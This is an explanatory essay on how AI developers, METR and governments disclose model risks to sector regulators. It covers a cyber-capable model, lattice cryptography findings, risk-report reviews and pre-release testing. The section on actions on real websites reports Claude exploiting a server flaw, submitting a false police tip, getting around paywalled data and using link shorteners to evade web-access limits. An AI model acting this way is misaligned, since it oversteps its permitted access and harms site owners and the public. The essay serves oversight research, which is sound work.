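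The order of warnings may not matter much for flaws that software makers can repair. If Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos found, a hospital can install the update even if its regulator knows nothing about the model. This is a strong argument for dealing with a risk at its source.

It works less well for old equipment. The British statement mentions systems their makers no longer support, and a hospital scanner that runs on one may never get an update. A medical regulator warned of the capability could ask manufacturers which devices contain such software, then tell hospitals to disconnect those devices from the internet. Without a warning, the regulator would not know that this had become urgent.

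Officials in other sectors could have looked for the event in public databases, but one of the main ones, the OECD's automated incident monitor, got key names wrong. It recorded the meeting under the title *US Regulators Warn Banks of AI-Driven Cyber Risks from Anthropic Model*, with an AI-generated summary that names the Treasury secretary as Janet Yellen and the model as "Claude Mitos". A search of the summaries for "Bessent" or "Mythos" would therefore miss it. The monitor did correctly class the event as a hazard, meaning something that could plausibly cause harm but has not yet done so.

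### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic was slower to report some of its models' behaviour. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, described actions Claude had taken on real websites during tests and internal work. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, and got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access.

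Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the real-world impact was minimal.

In one case, Anthropic set its Claude Haiku 4.5 model on 18 July to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form to suggest that it might have information about a killing, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. The site marked the tip as spam and did not forward it to the police.

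Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, as CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* confirms. That was 81 days after the tip. Officers looked for the tip in the site's records, and found it, only after Anthropic told them. It is unclear how much of the delay came before Anthropic discovered the incident.

Because the spam filter worked, there was no reason to report the tip. Neither the tip nor an unwanted form on another agency's website would have shown that Claude was involved, so only Anthropic could connect the cases. Anthropic then briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It did not name the organisations in its public report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

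A developer can also overlook incidents in its own logs. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and it reported three incidents on 30 July. The tests were meant to be simulations, but a mistake in their setup had connected the model to the internet.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that an earlier search had missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed them in August while preparing files for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found no other cases as serious.

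The January break-in therefore went unnoticed for about seven months, although Anthropic had the evidence all along. An outside reviewer found nothing itself but still helped, because Anthropic had to gather the files for it to read.

### Cryptography and disclosure to every sector

Encryption is a harder test of cross-sector warnings because banks, hospitals and phone companies rely on many of the same standards. A weakness in one standard could expose payments, patient records and calls at once.

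On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers reporting results that an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to resist future quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. The attack is a quantum algorithm whose running time on certain lattice problems grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problems get larger.

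In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (Cryptography Incident Review Group, 2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the two main US standards based on lattices. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to quantum-resistant encryption. The assessment is dated November, so the panel must have finished it by the day the papers came out. Three days later, NIST, which sets the standards, said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in the standards.

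This disclosure avoided the main weakness of the April meeting because a bank supervisor and a medical regulator could read the same papers on the same day without an invitation. They also did not need to understand lattices, because experts had already worked out what the attack meant for the standards their industries use.

In the same week, US officials urged organisations to replace older encryption faster because of a second, unpublished set of discoveries about cryptography now in use. The officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's papers, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

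Every sector heard this advice too, but few people outside government can judge how urgent it is. Publishing the method might help attackers before anyone could replace the encryption, but keeping it secret makes it harder to decide what to replace first. A medical regulator, for example, might have to choose whether to start with implanted devices, which are hard to update, or hospital networks, which hold more data. It would need to know which kinds of encryption are affected, and officials could perhaps tell it that much without revealing the attack.

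Publishing an attack in full is easiest when nobody uses the system yet. In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a new US standard for digital signatures, and HAWK's designers withdrew the candidate the next day. HAWK was not in use, so no bank or hospital had to do anything.

### What METR could check

All of these warnings depended on a developer's willingness to look for a problem and report it accurately. METR has tested the accuracy of such reporting several times by reviewing Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models. A March review (METR, 2026) covered the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and a May review (METR, 2026) covered the risk that AI would automate AI research. In both cases METR also reviewed a revised version and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match it, so outside review can change what a developer publishes.

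The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), came out in August. Anthropic listed as one limit of its analysis that important capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. A blogger's review of all 186 pages, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted Anthropic's admission that an automated filter related to chemical and biological weapons had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

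Anthropic also gave a low rating to the risk of catastrophe from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

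The reviewers read Anthropic's internal version of the report, and examples missing from the public version led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who read only the public version would probably have been more reassured than the reviewers were. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

METR had much more access for its next study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not study the fields that sector regulators oversee, but if models improve twice as fast, a regulator may have half as long to prepare for the next capability jump.

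In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it had not yet observed the required speed-up from current ones.

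Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's estimate. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been removed. This disclosure is better than a silent omission, but regulators still have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

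METR can also take its findings directly to lawmakers. Its president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that policymakers needed reliable, factual information about what AI systems had done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). The hearing followed an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

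### Government access before release

The US government has its own way to learn about models early. By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft had agreed to let CAISI review their models, according to Kutler and Weldon. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

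The government also has stronger tools. In June it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and the more restricted Fable 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for every customer. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, on conditions it had negotiated with the company.

Thirty days could be enough for a simple warning, such as the one to lenders in the payslip example, but it is a short time for anything several bodies must agree on. The joint British statement took 38 days, although it mostly repeated existing advice.

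Early access helps a sector regulator only if someone tells it what the tests found, and the government has not said whether anyone does. The White House finished its framework for testing AI models over the summer but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the details, as Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* on the group's website.

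In September the two sides agreed on which documents the government would look for. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government nevertheless declined to hand over the key ones. On 30 October it withheld all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July among them. The government withheld that document under exemptions for classified information, material protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

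It is reasonable to keep some of this secret, because a list of tests could help a developer prepare its model for them, and a description of a dangerous ability could help criminals. But Protect Democracy had also asked who the framework's "trusted partners" were and what the framework's legal authority was. Without those answers, outsiders cannot tell whether the FDA or the FCC would hear about a model that threatened hospitals or phone networks. The government's reply covered four bodies, including the Treasury, so the financial side of government may have some role.

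The testers' independence is also in doubt. CAISI, which the administration has renamed to include "Super Intelligence", is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that office decides who sees the test results, a medical regulator may have to wait for its permission to learn of a risk to hospitals. The government could partly settle this question by publishing a list of the agencies that receive results, without describing the tests or the models.
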